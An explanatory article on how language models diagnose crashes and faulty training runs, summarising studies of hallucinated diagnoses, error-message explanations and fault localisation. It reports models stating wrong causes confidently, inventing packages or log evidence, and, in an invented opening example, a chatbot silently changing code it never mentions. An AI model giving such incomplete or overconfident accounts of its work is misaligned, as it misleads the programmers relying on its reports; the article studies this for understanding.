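# Language models that diagnose software and training errors, and the risk of hallucinated diagnoses

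## What a diagnosis is and how it can be wrong

A diagnosis is a statement of what caused an observed failure. A language model is a program, fitted to large amounts of text, that produces text in reply to text. Programmers and the engineers who run online services ask such models for diagnoses when a program crashes, a service stops responding, or a machine-learning model makes poor predictions. The models are often right, but their wrong diagnoses sound just as confident and the person asking usually does not know the cause, so the errors are hard to spot.

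Bo, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Who's the Leader?*, gave eight university students with some grounding in machine learning a faulty script and let them use ChatGPT (4o-mini) freely. The script trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether a person has a high income. It had three faults. It didn't limit how complex the trees could grow. It split the data into training and test sets without shuffling, so the two sets differed systematically. And one income group was much smaller than the other, which hurt the predictions for that group. Despite these faults, the script runs to the end and prints a low score.

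Suppose a programmer pastes that script into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The chatbot answers without hedging that the input columns are on different scales and need standardising (bringing to a common scale). It provides a corrected script, which also switches shuffling on, a change the chatbot doesn't mention. The programmer runs the new script and the score goes up. This exchange is invented, but part of it is based on the study, in which a student asked ChatGPT for standardisation code and got it, although a random forest does not need it. Each tree only tests whether a value is above or below a threshold, and rescaling a column moves the threshold with it.

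### Symptom, cause and fix

In the invented exchange, the low score is the symptom, or what someone observes. The unshuffled split is a cause, something in the code or data that produced the symptom. The fix is the change that removes or reduces the symptom. A diagnosis is a claim only about the cause, so a fix can work even if the diagnosis is wrong. Here the score rose because of a line that the explanation didn't mention. The programmer has learned something false, and may well standardise the data for the next random forest without shuffling it.

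Software engineers often divide the path from cause to symptom into finer steps. A fault (the defect in the code) leads to an error (a wrong value or state inside the running program), which leads to a failure (the misbehaviour someone sees). *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) assesses whether a model's explanations capture this whole mechanism, and reports that repairs passed their tests more often when the explanations scored higher. The diagnosis and the fix are therefore related, but loosely, and the strength of the relationship can be measured in ordinary code, where developers' tests and repairs exist for comparison.

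Nguyen Tung, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Incorrect LLM Explanations for Automated Program Repair*, collected 1,756 explanations that three automatic repair systems had written beside their patches. Experienced programmers compared each explanation with the developers' own repair and found 69.3% of them incorrect. The systems ran on CodeLlama and GPT-4o, which are now old, so the figure is a poor guide to current models. In one case, a Java method returned a string without first checking that it existed. One system explained the bug as returning the string at all, though returning it was correct in most cases. The system's patch was also wrong, but it passed every available test.

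Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, looked for the same gap in GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, using 832 real bugs from Java projects. In one task, each model wrote a patch and new tests for the bug. A valid test must fail on the faulty program and pass on the developers' repaired version, so writing one requires correctly understanding when the bug occurs and what the program should do instead. Depending on the model, 45.7% to 67.7% of the tests that accompanied passing patches were invalid. This evidence is indirect, because a test can also be invalid if a minor mistake keeps it from running. Still, it suggests that a model can write a passing patch without diagnosing the bug correctly.

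A correct diagnosis still matters for repair. In *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement* (2025), a study of models repairing bugs that earlier code changes had introduced, misidentified causes were the largest category of failed repairs, at 44.07%.

### Training runs, overfitting and underfitting

The script in the opening case failed without crashing, and understanding why such a failure is harder to diagnose requires knowing how training works. A training run is one execution of the process that fits a machine-learning model to data. The programmer supplies training data, usually examples with the right answers attached. For a neural network, the type of model behind chatbots, the process then repeats a short cycle. The model makes predictions on some of the examples, a formula turns the gap between the predictions and the right answers into a single number called the loss,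 and the process adjusts the model's internal values slightly to lower the loss.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, describes a healthy training run. Over 313 steps, the loss fell from 1.286 to 0.307, and the share of next tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model predicted correctly rose from 75.4% to 93.3%.

The goal of training is a model that does well on examples it was not fitted to. A low loss on the training data does not guarantee this, because the right answers to those examples were part of the training. The programmer therefore holds back some of the data, called the validation data, and measures the loss on it separately. A model overfits when it fits the training data so closely that it does worse on new data. In the extreme, it reproduces the training answers and has no general rule to apply elsewhere. Underfitting is the opposite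 problem, in which the model fails to fit even the training data well.

Two training runs can both end with a validation loss of 0.60, one because the model overfits (training loss 0.05) and the other because it underfits (training loss 0.58). Real curves are seldom this clear, but the example shows how someone who looks only at performance on new data can confuse the two problems.

Overfitting and underfitting need opposite remedies. An overfitting model can be made smaller, trained for less time, penalised more for complexity or given more data. An underfitting model can be made larger, trained for longer or penalised less. Bo and colleagues' script had an overfitting fault, and their example solution was to cap the depth of the trees. The same cap would make an underfitting model worse, so a wrong diagnosis here does more harm than just wasting time.

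### How visible a failure is

A diagnosis is generally easier to check when the failure is easier to notice.

A program that crashes with an error message is relatively easy to diagnose. In many languages the message is a traceback, which reports the error and the chain of calls that led to it. The defect may be far from the line where the program stopped, but the programmer has a specific event to explain and can usually reproduce it. If the program still crashes in the same way after the proposed change, the diagnosis or the fix is wrong, and checking this may take only a minute.

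When an online service fails, everyone can see that it is down, but the cause is hard to find. The service consists of many programs on many machines, each writing its own logs, and one fault can set off alarms in parts that are working properly. Root cause analysis means tracing such a failure back to the fault that started it. Checking a diagnosis is slow because engineers cannot simply replay the outage. They can undo the suspected change and wait, but the service may recover for some other reason in the meantime. Large training jobs, which also run across many machines, have the same difficulty. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a production platform on which diagnosing an escalated training failure took 34.7 hours on average.

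A run that finishes with poor results produces no error, only a lower score than someone hoped for. Bo and colleagues point out that the best achievable result on a dataset is usually unknown, so there is no line between pass and fail, and that faults in machine-learning code can compound one another. They found by experiment that the best this type of model could reach with their script was about 0.32, on a score from 0 to 1 that rewards finding the high earners without false alarms. The unmodified script scored 0.16, and the students' final scores ranged from 0 to 0.28. At least one student therefore ended with a lower score than the unmodified script, even though every student had identified at least one real problem.

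The hardest faults to diagnose are silent failures, which raise no error and leave the usual signals looking normal. Wen and colleagues tested the training of five language models on three software frameworks at Amazon and found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. In one, the software had loaded some of a model's internal tables with rows and columns swapped. The tables were square, so no check on their shape could catch the error. The loss started at 17.08, where a correct load gives 1.48, but it then fell, and the run passed the checks for stable training. Reading the code that loads the model revealed the fault, and comparing one training step with a trusted reference confirmed it. Someone who only watches the loss fall has little reason to do either, or to ask for a diagnosis.

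*torchtest2* (2026) examined 28 reported bugs in programs written with PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. Thirteen raised an error, nine were silent, and six turned out to be questions rather than bugs. The sample is too small to generalise from, but it suggests that silent faults are not rare.

Each step along this ranking removes evidence that could contradict a wrong diagnosis: first the repeatable crash, then the visible outage, and finally any sign that something is wrong. A false claim that the learning rate (which sets how large each adjustment in training is) is too high can go undetected for weeks, while the next run of the program would expose a false explanation of a crash.

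### Hallucinated diagnoses and their forms

A hallucination is false or invented content that a language model presents as fact. *Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026), a study of generated code, distinguishes hallucination from ordinary error by whether a perfect debugger could repair the code without replacing what it depends on. A sorting routine with a wrong boundary contains an error, because the algorithm exists and only the boundary needs correcting. Code that imports a module nobody ever wrote is a hallucination, because debugging cannot create the module. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) makes a similar distinction and adds that hallucinations often come with high confidence.

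A hallucinated diagnosis is a wrong cause that a model states as established although the evidence does not support it. A model that lists a wrong cause among several worth checking has made a mistake, but it has not hallucinated. A correct cause stated without support also falls outside the definition, though anyone who acts on it is relying on luck.

Published figures for hallucination often use wider definitions. Cai and colleagues count any patch that is not a valid repair as a hallucination, and found hallucinations in 72.7% of the 812 repairs they inspected by hand. The hallucinations closest to a wrong diagnosis are patches that changed a part of the program that had not caused the bug. These make up 45.9% of the hallucinations, or about a third of all the inspected repairs.

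Wrong diagnoses take four forms, which can overlap. The crudest is the invented fact, as in "the settings fail to load because you have not installed `dotenv-vault-lite`", a package that does not exist. When Dasu and colleagues asked 17 models for help with using it, 16 tried to help, and one of them supplied an installation command, a list of options and a security tip. This was a hard test because the prompt contained the false name. The rate is much lower when the prompt does not. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, put ordinary programming questions to five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, and found that 3.6–5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. Invented facts are the easiest form to catch because you can look them up. Successful installation proves little, however, since attackers can register the invented names.

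A model can also invent evidence. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 16 reasoning failures in smaller open models diagnosing cloud systems, including citing alerts or log entries that did not exist.

A diagnosis can fail by restating the symptom as the cause. For example, "Email is arriving late because of a delay in Gmail's delivery" only repeats the complaint. The example is adapted from a real outage in April 2022, which *CloudIR-Bench* (Tran, Ha and colleagues, 2026) includes in its collection of incident reports. Google's engineers traced the outage to a configuration change that had disrupted how Gmail handled traffic. Riddell and colleagues' catalogue includes a similar error, in which the diagnosis blames a component that only detected the problem. Such answers are hard to refute because much of what they contain is true.

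A diagnosis can also name a real type of fault that is absent from the case at hand. One explanation in Nguyen Tung and colleagues' collection concerns a short Java method that converts two strings to capitals and searches for one inside the other. It wrongly attributes the method's bug to a stack overflow on certain inputs. Stack overflows are common, but this bug was not one. Saying that a model overfits when it underfits is the same kind of error. Looking up the term will not reveal the mistake, because the term is genuine and its description is accurate. Only evidence from the particular program or run can show that the fault is missing.

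The last form is a guess stated as certain, such as "Your learning rate is too high" in reply to someone who has given only a final score. The guess may turn out to be correct, but the evidence doesn't justify the certainty. In 20.34% of the failures analysed in *From Empirical Evaluation to Context-Aware Enhancement*, the right repair depended on information found neither in the code the model had received nor in the error message. In such cases the model should abstain, which means answering that the cause cannot be determined from the evidence given. Models often give a cause anyway. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) reports this of agents, language models that take actions with tools over several steps, and Dasu and colleagues found that 66% of the hallucinations in their test carried no caveat. Given only a validation loss of 0.60, "the model overfits" and "the model underfits" are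 equally defensible, and the useful reply is to ask for the training loss.

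## Explaining error messages

A programmer who asks a language model about a crash gives it the error message and the code, gets back an explanation and a proposed change, and runs the program again. The rerun quickly tests the change, but it is weaker evidence for the explanation, which can be false even when the crash is gone.

### From the traceback to the rerun

Moraru, Biswas and Gadiraju (2026), in *Beyond the Traceback*, gave people faulty Python programs to repair. One program calls `maximum`, a function Python does not have (the real one is `max`). Its traceback shows that the main program called a function on line 26, that function called another on line 23, and the program stopped on line 13 when it tried to use `maximum`. The last line of the traceback gives the error type, `NameError`, and the name Python could not find.

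The model receives this text, usually with the surrounding code and a request to explain the error and suggest a fix. *Debugging Without Error Messages* (Salmon and Santos, 2025) cites earlier tests in which models produced a perfect fix 11% of the time from the error message alone and 79% of the time when they also had the source code. Many different programs can produce the same message about an undefined name, so a model that sees only the message can only answer in general terms. Even with the code, the input usually lacks the state of the program at the moment of the crash, such as the values of its variables and the contents of its data files.

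The model then has to connect the message to a line of code. A chatbot usually does this without running the program, using patterns from its training text, which contains many error messages and people's answers to them. In the `maximum` program the connection is easy because the traceback ends on the faulty line.

In a harder program from Moraru and colleagues, a string on line 17 opens with three quotation marks but closes with only two. Python therefore ends the string at the next set of three, which should open a different string. This mispairs the later sets and leaves the last one, on line 36, without a partner. Python's message points to line 36, where the code is fine. The researchers told their model, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, to work out the line from the code instead of copying it from the message, and it found the real fault. Three of the nine people who saw only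 Python's message repaired the program, compared with 11 of the 17 who saw one of the model's explanations. These groups are too small to settle anything, but an explanation can add the most when the error message points to the wrong line.

A language model usually explains an error and proposes a fix in the same reply. The explanation and fix tend to agree because both follow from the same guess about the cause, so their agreement is not evidence that the guess is right.

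The programmer then reruns the program. If the same error returns, the model's answer did not fix it. A different error is harder to interpret, because the program may have got past the original fault and reached another one, or the change may have broken something. Either way, the programmer gives the model the new traceback and tries again.

*Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?* (2025) compared programmers who debugged with and without a language model in Eiffel, a little-used programming language. Some participants got stuck in "hallucination loops", in which the model gave wrong advice and they kept following it with no prospect of success. Novices still solved clearly more problems with the model, while experienced programmers did somewhat better without it.

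### One crash, two explanations

If the rerun produces no error, the operation that crashed now works, but this may mean less than it seems to. A hypothetical PyTorch script can illustrate this.

The script predicts how much electricity a building will use in each of five hours, from readings of temperature, humidity and light. The readings sit in a tensor, PyTorch's term for a grid of numbers. The data file has one row for each sensor, so the tensor has three rows and five columns. The script passes the tensor to a layer, `nn.Linear(3, 1)`, which takes rows of three numbers and returns one number per row. The script crashes with this message:

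`RuntimeError: mat1 and mat2 shapes cannot be multiplied (3x5 and 3x1)`

Here `mat1` is the tensor of readings and `mat2` holds the layer's three weights. Matrix multiplication requires the first matrix to have as many columns as the second has rows, but `mat1` has five columns and `mat2` has three rows.

One model correctly diagnoses that the rows and columns are swapped. The layer expects a row for each hour, but the file has a row for each sensor. The model's suggested fix is `readings.transpose(0, 1)`, which swaps them back.

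Another model answers that the loading code has cut the readings into rows of five when it should have cut them into rows of three. It proposes `readings.reshape(5, 3)`. This diagnosis is wrong, but the fix also produces five rows of three, and the crash disappears. The damage becomes visible if every temperature is written as 1, every humidity as 2 and every light reading as 3:

```
loaded           after transpose    after reshape
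1 1 1 1 1        1 2 3              1 1 1
2 2 2 2 2        1 2 3              1 1 2
3 3 3 3 3        1 2 3              2 2 2
                 1 2 3              2 3 3
                 1 2 3              3 3 3
```

After `transpose`, each row holds one hour's temperature, humidity and light. `reshape` keeps the fifteen numbers in their original order and splits them into rows of three, so the first row holds the temperatures of three different hours and the second mixes two temperatures with a humidity. The layer still accepts these rows because it checks only how many numbers each row has.

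These grids come from a post on PyTorch's forum, *Do not use view() or reshape() to swap dimensions of tensors!*, where the same mistake scrambles sequences before they enter a neural network. The post reports that the mistake appears in many GitHub projects and in forum questions from people whose networks ran but did not learn properly. It warns that such a network may still learn something, but from the wrong pattern. One reader replied that they had lost six months to the problem. PyTorch's documentation page for *torch.Tensor.view* has a similar warning in its examples. A transposed tensor and one rearranged with `view`, which works much like `reshape`, have the same shape, but a test for equal contents returns `False`.

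The wrong diagnosis is plausible because it would be right for a different file. If the file listed the readings hour by hour in one long sequence, and the loading code had cut that sequence into rows of five, `reshape` would repair the tensor and `transpose` would scramble it. The error message would be identical, so the correct diagnosis can't be determined from the message and the layer's definition. It can be determined by printing the first row of the tensor, because if that row contains five temperatures, each row is a sensor.

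PyTorch itself recommends `reshape` in an error message, reproduced in a blog post by ezyang (2025), that appears when someone tries to flatten a transposed tensor with `view`. The advice is sound for that error. It might plausibly also lead models to suggest `reshape` for other shape errors, though none of the studies described here tested this.

A programmer would notice some wrong fixes for this crash within seconds. If a model blamed the layer and changed it to `nn.Linear(5, 1)`, the multiplication would work, but the layer would return three predictions, one per sensor, and the script would crash again when it compared them with a column of five recorded values. With `reshape`, the number of predictions is right, so the mistake would not cause a later crash.

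### How often the explanations are right

In *Using Large Language Models to Enhance Programming Error Messages* (2022), Leinonen, Reeves and colleagues tested Codex, an OpenAI model for code, on nine Python error messages that earlier research had ranked among the least readable. They knew of no earlier attempt to improve error messages with large language models. They wrote three programs that triggered each message and collected three answers for each program, 81 in all. Two researchers with teaching experience rated every answer. They judged the explanation correct in 48% of ratings, the fix correct in 33%, and the answer an improvement on Python's own message in 54%.

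Codex's temperature setting controls the randomness of its output. When the researchers set it to zero, explanations were correct in 56–78% of ratings, depending on the type of program, compared with 33–47% at the default setting.

The weakest results came from programs with a piece missing. One stopped directly after `while True:`, with no loop body, and Python reported that the file had ended unexpectedly. Codex blamed the indentation and advised adding spaces. It also blamed indentation when the real mistake was a capital letter in `If` and `Else`. Beginners often make indentation errors, but neither program contained one. Leinonen and colleagues noticed that these wrong answers sounded about as confident as the right ones.

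Codex is long out of date, and in January 2025 Salmon and Santos published a more favourable result for GPT-3.5, the model that launched ChatGPT. They gave it 40 short programs by school pupils, without the error messages, which makes the task harder. Three raters judged 28 of the explanations useful and 12 misleading. Neither adding a sample explanation to the prompt nor fine-tuning the model (training it further) on 60 handwritten explanations reliably changed the ratio of useful to misleading explanations. Across the three versions, the ratio ranged from 2.4 to 3.3. A pupil would have received a misleading explanation about a quarter of the time, with nothing in it to show that it was misleading.

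The pupils wrote in TigerJython, a teaching language based on Python 2, and the prompt specified Python 2. GPT-3.5 still sometimes discussed Python 3, the version that most Python code now uses. Raters found irrelevant extra information in ten of the 120 explanations, and in eight of these it concerned compatibility with Python 3.

Mora (2025), in *Assesing ChatGPT's ability to detect and correct programming errors in Stata do-files*, examined a less mainstream language, that of Stata, a statistics package that many social scientists use. Mora prepared 225 scripts at beginner, intermediate and advanced level, about 95% of them with an error. Mora sent each one to GPT-3.5 without Stata's log of the failed run, to GPT-3.5 with the log, and to the newer GPT-4o with the log. ChatGPT offered an acceptable solution to 17.8% of the requests without the log and 66.4% of those with it.

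That comparison slightly overstates the log's benefit, because half of the answers produced with a log came from the better model. But the gain is large for GPT-3.5 alone. Its success rate rose from 8.1% without the log to 66.1% with it when the error was a command or option that Stata does not have, and from 12.9% to 48.2% for syntax errors. The log shows where Stata stopped and what it printed there, while without it the model has to find the error by reading the code.

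Mora also found false statements about how Stata behaves in 58.7% of the answers generated without the log and 22.2% of those generated with it. GPT-3.5 wrote that Stata can't average a variable with missing values, and GPT-4o wrote that the `tabulate` command has no `generate()` option. Both statements are false. A user could check them in the manual, but a beginner who asks why a script failed is unlikely to know that they should.

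Even with the log, the success rate fell as the scripts became harder, from 84.0% for beginners' scripts to 41.3% for advanced ones. The advanced scripts used custom programs, which made them more complicated, and a setting that suppresses most of Stata's output, which left less evidence in the log.

In a separate request, Mora asked each model whether it knew what the error was. When GPT-4o answered yes, its solution still failed in 22.9% of cases overall and in 44.1% of cases with advanced scripts. GPT-3.5 failed about as often after a yes (42.1%) as after a no (39.9%), so its answer did little to predict failure. Ten of the scripts contained no error, but Mora still asked for an explanation of the error, and GPT-3.5 never replied that the script was fine.

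Current models are much stronger than any of these and would surely do better on most of the same tasks. The effect of the log is more likely to persist, because even a better model needs a source for the facts of the crash.

### Why a correct explanation may not speed people up

*Not the Silver Bullet* (Santos and Becker, 2024) tested how people use correct explanations of errors. 106 first-year students at a European university each repaired six short C programs that did not compile. For each program, a student saw the compiler's own message, one that Santos had written by hand, or an explanation from GPT-4. All of GPT-4's explanations contained a correct fix and the full corrected program, and none had a major technical error. The researchers timed each repair.

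Repairs were faster with GPT-4's explanations than with the compiler's messages on one program out of six, and slower on another. The table shows the difference in median repair time where it was statistically significant.

| Fault in the program | GPT-4 explanation | Handwritten message |
|---|---|---|
| Two sides of an assignment swapped | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| `#const` written for `#define` | no clear difference | 44 seconds faster |
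| Reserved word used as a name | 29 seconds faster | 63 seconds faster |
| Missing parameter | 15 seconds slower | no clear difference |
| Missing curly brace | no clear difference | 122 seconds faster |
| Constant given a new value | no clear difference | 53 seconds faster |

Students also fixed four of the six programs faster with the handwritten messages than with GPT-4's, although both recommended equivalent fixes. Hallucinated diagnoses therefore can't explain the difference.

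Layout and length are one possible explanation. For the program with `#const`, the handwritten message states the error in one line, shows the offending line of code, and suggests a corrected line. GPT-4's version repeats the compiler's message, spends two paragraphs on how C handles such instructions, reprints the whole program, and explains the change again. The student has to find the one line that differs. Santos and Becker add that some students may have read only the compiler's message at the top, in which case the experiment partly compared that message with itself.

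A programmer who is given an explanation also has to understand and judge it instead of looking for the fault, and this takes time even when the explanation is correct. Santos and Becker draw on research into automation, which finds that it can shift people from producing things to checking them and somewhat weaken their understanding of the problem.

Another limit is that the tasks were easy. Students repaired the program in 98% of attempts, so better messages could do little except shorten the repair time, and the median student had few minutes to save. The person who wrote the messages by hand had also designed the faults, an advantage that no compiler or model has in practice.

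The students still preferred GPT-4's explanations to the compiler's messages, rating them 0.69 points higher on average on a scale from −2 to 2. They rated the handwritten explanations 1.27 points higher than the compiler's messages. Asking the students whether GPT-4's explanations helped would have made the explanations look much more useful than timing the students did.

Moraru and colleagues found a similar gap between how much people liked the messages and how well they performed with them, and also tried to fit the explanation to the reader. They used a short Python test and years of experience to place 38 of their 103 participants in a lower-skill group and 65 in a higher-skill group. Each participant then had three attempts to repair one of four faulty programs, with one of three messages: Python's own, a short "pragmatic" rewrite that hinted at a fix, or a longer "contingent" rewrite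 with more guidance about the cause. The longer style was meant to suit less experienced programmers.

If anything, the longer rewrite helped the more skilled participants more than the less skilled. Among the less skilled, 42% repaired the program with the longer rewrite, 54% with the short one and 46% with Python's message. Among the more skilled, the figures were 90%, 82% and 68%. Each less skilled group had only 12 or 13 people, so a single repair changes its percentage by about eight points, and the ordering could easily be chance. Participants rated the short rewrites clearer and less tiring to read, but neither rewrite produced a statistically significant gain in repairs or speed.

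The rewrites may have helped even though the differences were not significant. With both skill groups pooled, 60% of participants repaired the program with Python's message, 71% with the short rewrite and 73% with the longer one. A gain of that size would matter in practice, but a study with about 35 people per message is too small to confirm it or rule it out. Moraru and colleagues also cite a large randomised study by Wang, Mitchell and Piech (2024), in which GPT-written messages reduced the number of repeated runs and further attempts among people learning Python. These results suggest that correct explanations probably help a little with short programs, though less than people who receive them believe, and that the benefit depends heavily on the particular error.

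Short exercises may also miss the larger benefit of explanations. A programmer who already understands the code needs little explanation, but someone facing a crash deep in an unfamiliar library may save an afternoon, which none of these experiments measured.

### What editors and notebooks do with an error

Getting an error message explained often no longer requires pasting it into a chatbot. VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, lets people attach error output to a request, and its *AI features cheat sheet* suggests a request as short as "Fix this failure and run the relevant tests." An agent then carries out the whole loop of explaining the error, changing the code and rerunning the tests by itself.

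The same applies to notebooks, which are documents made of blocks of code (cells) that a person runs one at a time. Microsoft's *Python in Visual Studio Code April 2025 Release* (2025) describes a new option to add a cell's output, including errors, to the chat. VS Code's guide to notebooks describes an agent that creates the cells and can run the code to check the result.

Crashes in notebooks are harder to explain than crashes in the short programs used in the experiments. A notebook's cells share memory and can run in any order, so the cause of a crash may be in another cell or in the order in which someone ran them. *JunoBench* (2025), a collection of reproducible crashes in machine-learning notebooks, reports results from *CRANE-LLM* (2026), in which leading models tried to detect and diagnose crashes by reading a notebook's cells. They scored between 57.7% and 64.6% on F1, which falls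 when a model misses real crashes or reports false ones.

Databricks, whose notebooks are popular for data analysis, has an assistant called Genie Code with separate features for simple and harder errors. Quick Fix handles errors that need only a single-line change. According to Microsoft's *Get coding help from Genie Code*, it suggests the change unprompted, and clicking "Accept and run" applies it and continues the program. For harder errors, users can click the Diagnose Error button below the failed cell. This feature also covers errors in the environment, meaning the software installed around the program, according to Databricks' *Genie Code features and capabilities*. Databricks says that in the assistant's agent mode, the tool can make further changes and try fixes repeatedly.

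According to Microsoft's *What is Databricks Assistant?*, the earlier Databricks Assistant receives the code in the cells, table descriptions, the user's text and, for fixing errors, the traceback. It does not receive the results of the user's queries. This protects the data, but in the sensor example it would also hide the one thing that separates the two diagnoses. An agent that can run code has a better chance of telling them apart if it prints the first row before it changes anything.

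One argument for short fixes comes from Sujitha's *Introducing Databricks Assistant Quick Fix*, which reports that more than 70% of errors are simple mistakes that need no long explanation. Databricks found that users accepted Quick Fix suggestions more often than those from Diagnose Error, with improvements of 12–20% for five common types of error. This fits the students' preference for short messages, but acceptance rates don't show whether a fix was correct, and even a simple error can have a wrong fix that runs. Suppose a query refers to a column named `price`, but the table has only `list_price` and `sale_price`. Either replacement removes the error, but if the assistant picks the wrong one, clicking "Accept and run" will return the wrong prices.

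## Finding faults by reading the program

When a training program runs to the end but produces a model that scores poorly, the programmer has no error message to show a chatbot, so they paste in the code and ask what is wrong with it. The chatbot usually replies with a list of possible causes.

As with error messages, the chatbot relies on patterns from its training text, using them to find where the pasted program departs from the usual form. *A study on Prompt Design, Advantages and Limitations of ChatGPT* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2023) describes a program that turns its labels into one yes-or-no column per category, which programmers do when a model must choose between categories. But it then computes the loss with a formula meant for predicting quantities. A careful reader can see this mismatch without running the program.

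Other faulty programs contain no such contradiction. One in the same collection was supposed to learn a straight line, but it ended in a sigmoid, a function whose results always lie between 0 and 1. A straight line's values can go outside that range. The only hint in the code was the name of the data file, `Linear Data.csv`. ChatGPT replied that the program seemed correct and suggested tidying the comments.

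### Scoring a list of suspects

Recall and precision measure how good such a list is. Recall is the share of real faults that the list includes, and precision is the share of listed faults that are real.

The random forest script from the opening example had three faults: trees of unlimited depth, an unshuffled split and one income group much smaller than the other. Suppose a model lists six suspected faults. Two are real, the tree depth and the split. The other four are wrong: unscaled columns, too few trees, duplicate columns, and a learning rate that is too high, although random forests have no learning rate. The list includes two of the three real faults, so recall is 2/3, or 0.67. Two of its six entries are real, so precision is 2/6, or 0.33.

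The F score combines the two numbers, and a weight, β, sets how much more recall counts than precision:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1 the two count equally, and the list scores 0.44. Researchers looking for faults often consider missing a real one worse than investigating a false one. With β = 3, which reflects that preference, the same list scores 0.61.

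That choice rewards long lists. If the model had named only two of the three real faults and no false ones, it would score 0.69. If it had named all three and seven false ones, it would score 0.81. This ranking makes sense when checking a suspected fault takes a minute, but much less sense when each check means training a model for two days.

Precision is also the same whether the model presents the six suspects as established faults or only as things worth checking.

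### GPT-4 against the older tools

Fault localisation is the task of identifying the faulty part of a program. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) compared GPT-4 on this task with four tools designed for programs that train neural networks.

They needed programs whose faults they already knew. Most were working programs that someone had deliberately damaged by changing one thing, such as the learning rate, the loss formula or the number of epochs (passes over the training data). They chose 25 of these seeded faults, all of which hurt performance clearly without wrecking it. They also examined 58 faulty programs that earlier researchers had collected from the question site Stack Overflow and from GitHub. Only nine, with one to five faults each, passed their checks that the fault was reproducible and that the published fix helped. Some tools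 could not handle some programs, so the localisation test used 13 seeded faults and the nine real programs.

GPT-4 received the code, usually with the task and the name of the dataset, and a general hint that the design or the settings might be wrong. It did not run the program. The researchers sent each prompt ten times, and one researcher matched the replies to fault types by hand. The table gives the average scores, and its last column also counts alternative fixes as correct.

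| Tool | How it looks for faults | Recall | Precision | Recall with alternative fixes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Reads the code | 0.84 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| DeepFD | Trains the program 20 times and classifies the measurements | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.61 |
| Neuralint | Checks the network's structure against 23 rules | 0.22 | 0.23 | 0.39 |
| UMLAUT | Applies ten rules of thumb to the program and its training | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
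| DeepDiagnosis | Watches training for known symptoms | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.20 |

GPT-4 found far more faults than any of the tools, and took about 15 seconds per program, compared with four and a half minutes for DeepFD. Reading the program worked better than watching the training, likely because the tools recognise only the faults their designers anticipated, while GPT-4 had probably seen thousands of similar programs.

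The precision of 0.39 means that around six in ten of the faults GPT-4 named were not there. GPT-4 gave 6.5 answers per query on average, and the precision covers only the 58% that translated into a specific fault type. The rest were assumptions, general recommendations and good practice, which a user still has to read. On the seeded programs, each with a single fault, GPT-4 always named the right one, but in a list of about six. Kim and colleagues asked for the faults in order but ignored the order in the scoring, because the other tools do not provide one. The results therefore don't show how often the first fault listed was correct, which matters most to someone who tries the suggestions one at a time.

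GPT-4's recall was 0.62 on the real programs and 1.00 on the seeded ones. One possible reason is that real programs often have several faults at once. The seeded programs may also have been easier because they were altered versions of standard programs for well-known datasets. Kim and colleagues point out that the seeded faults cannot have been in GPT-4's training text, but the original programs might have been, and a model trained on the originals can detect what has changed.

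The last column of the table accounts for valid fixes missing from the answer key. A network that learns too slowly might do equally well with a higher learning rate or more epochs. If the key contains only the learning rate, a tool that suggests more epochs scores zero. Kim and colleagues therefore searched for other repairs by changing one setting after another, training every candidate ten times, and keeping those that did at least as well as the known fix. They found an average of 69 alternatives per seeded fault and 28 per real program. When they scored each list against the alternative closest to it, GPT-4's recall rose to 0.91 and its precision to 0.46. On the real programs its recall rose to 0.79.

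This is fairer to the tools, but also more generous than it looks, since a list is more likely to match one of 69 answers by luck. It also makes it harder to tell a diagnosis from a fix. The cause of a seeded fault is whatever the researchers changed, so a tool that names the number of epochs when they changed a different setting has found only a remedy. For many training settings, though, it seems right to say that the learning rate and the number of epochs are wrong only in relation to each other. Either is then a fair answer, so the choice of which to call the cause of a poor run is sometimes a matter of convention.

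### Repairs that did not need the diagnosis

Kim and colleagues also tested whether models could repair the programs. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo the task, the dataset and the code, and asked for better settings. The models' settings improved 28 of the 30 programs by a statistically significant margin. Two automatic search methods, which train many variants and keep the best, each improved 19, and random search improved 17. AutoTrainer, a tool that monitors training for problems and applies built-in remedies, improved 10. GPT-4's median repair was as good as the known fix.

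Several details suggest that the models did not understand what was wrong. In a preliminary test, telling the model which settings were faulty hardly changed the results. The benchmark also had seven damaged versions of a program that sorts Reuters news stories by topic. GPT-4's repairs brought all seven to an accuracy of 0.81, whichever setting the researchers had damaged, compared with 0.82 for the intact program. On the seeded faults, the GPT models' successful repairs contained on average only 18% of the changes in the known fix. The simplest explanation is that the models supplied settings that generally work for such a dataset, with little need to identify the broken one.

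That is useful when the dataset is familiar but may help less with unusual ones. One of the real programs predicted a quantity, and its only fault was the learning rate. GPT-4's lists of suspected faults nearly always missed it (recall 0.10). Its repairs reduced the error from 7.20 to 4.16 on average, whereas the known fix reduced it to 0.13 and random search to 0.91. In another program, the known fix included preparing the data differently, but the experiment let the models change only settings. Accuracy stayed at 0.10, compared with 0.99 for the known fix.

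### Knowing what the program is for

Cao and colleagues tested ChatGPT running GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old, but their results still show what a reader of code needs to know. They gave it 34 faulty training programs containing 72 faults and asked it to say whether each program was buggy and, if so, to repair it. Counting the best of five attempts, ChatGPT recognised 27 of the 34 programs as faulty, found 23 of the 72 faults and repaired 16. It often flagged outdated function names, missing comments and poor variable names while missing the faults that ruined the training.

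One of ChatGPT's mistakes is a clear example of a hallucinated diagnosis. It mistook a classifier, which sorts examples into categories, for a regression program, which predicts quantities, and wrongly blamed the function in the output layer. The diagnosis might well have been right for a regression program, and the explanation would have been just as convincing.

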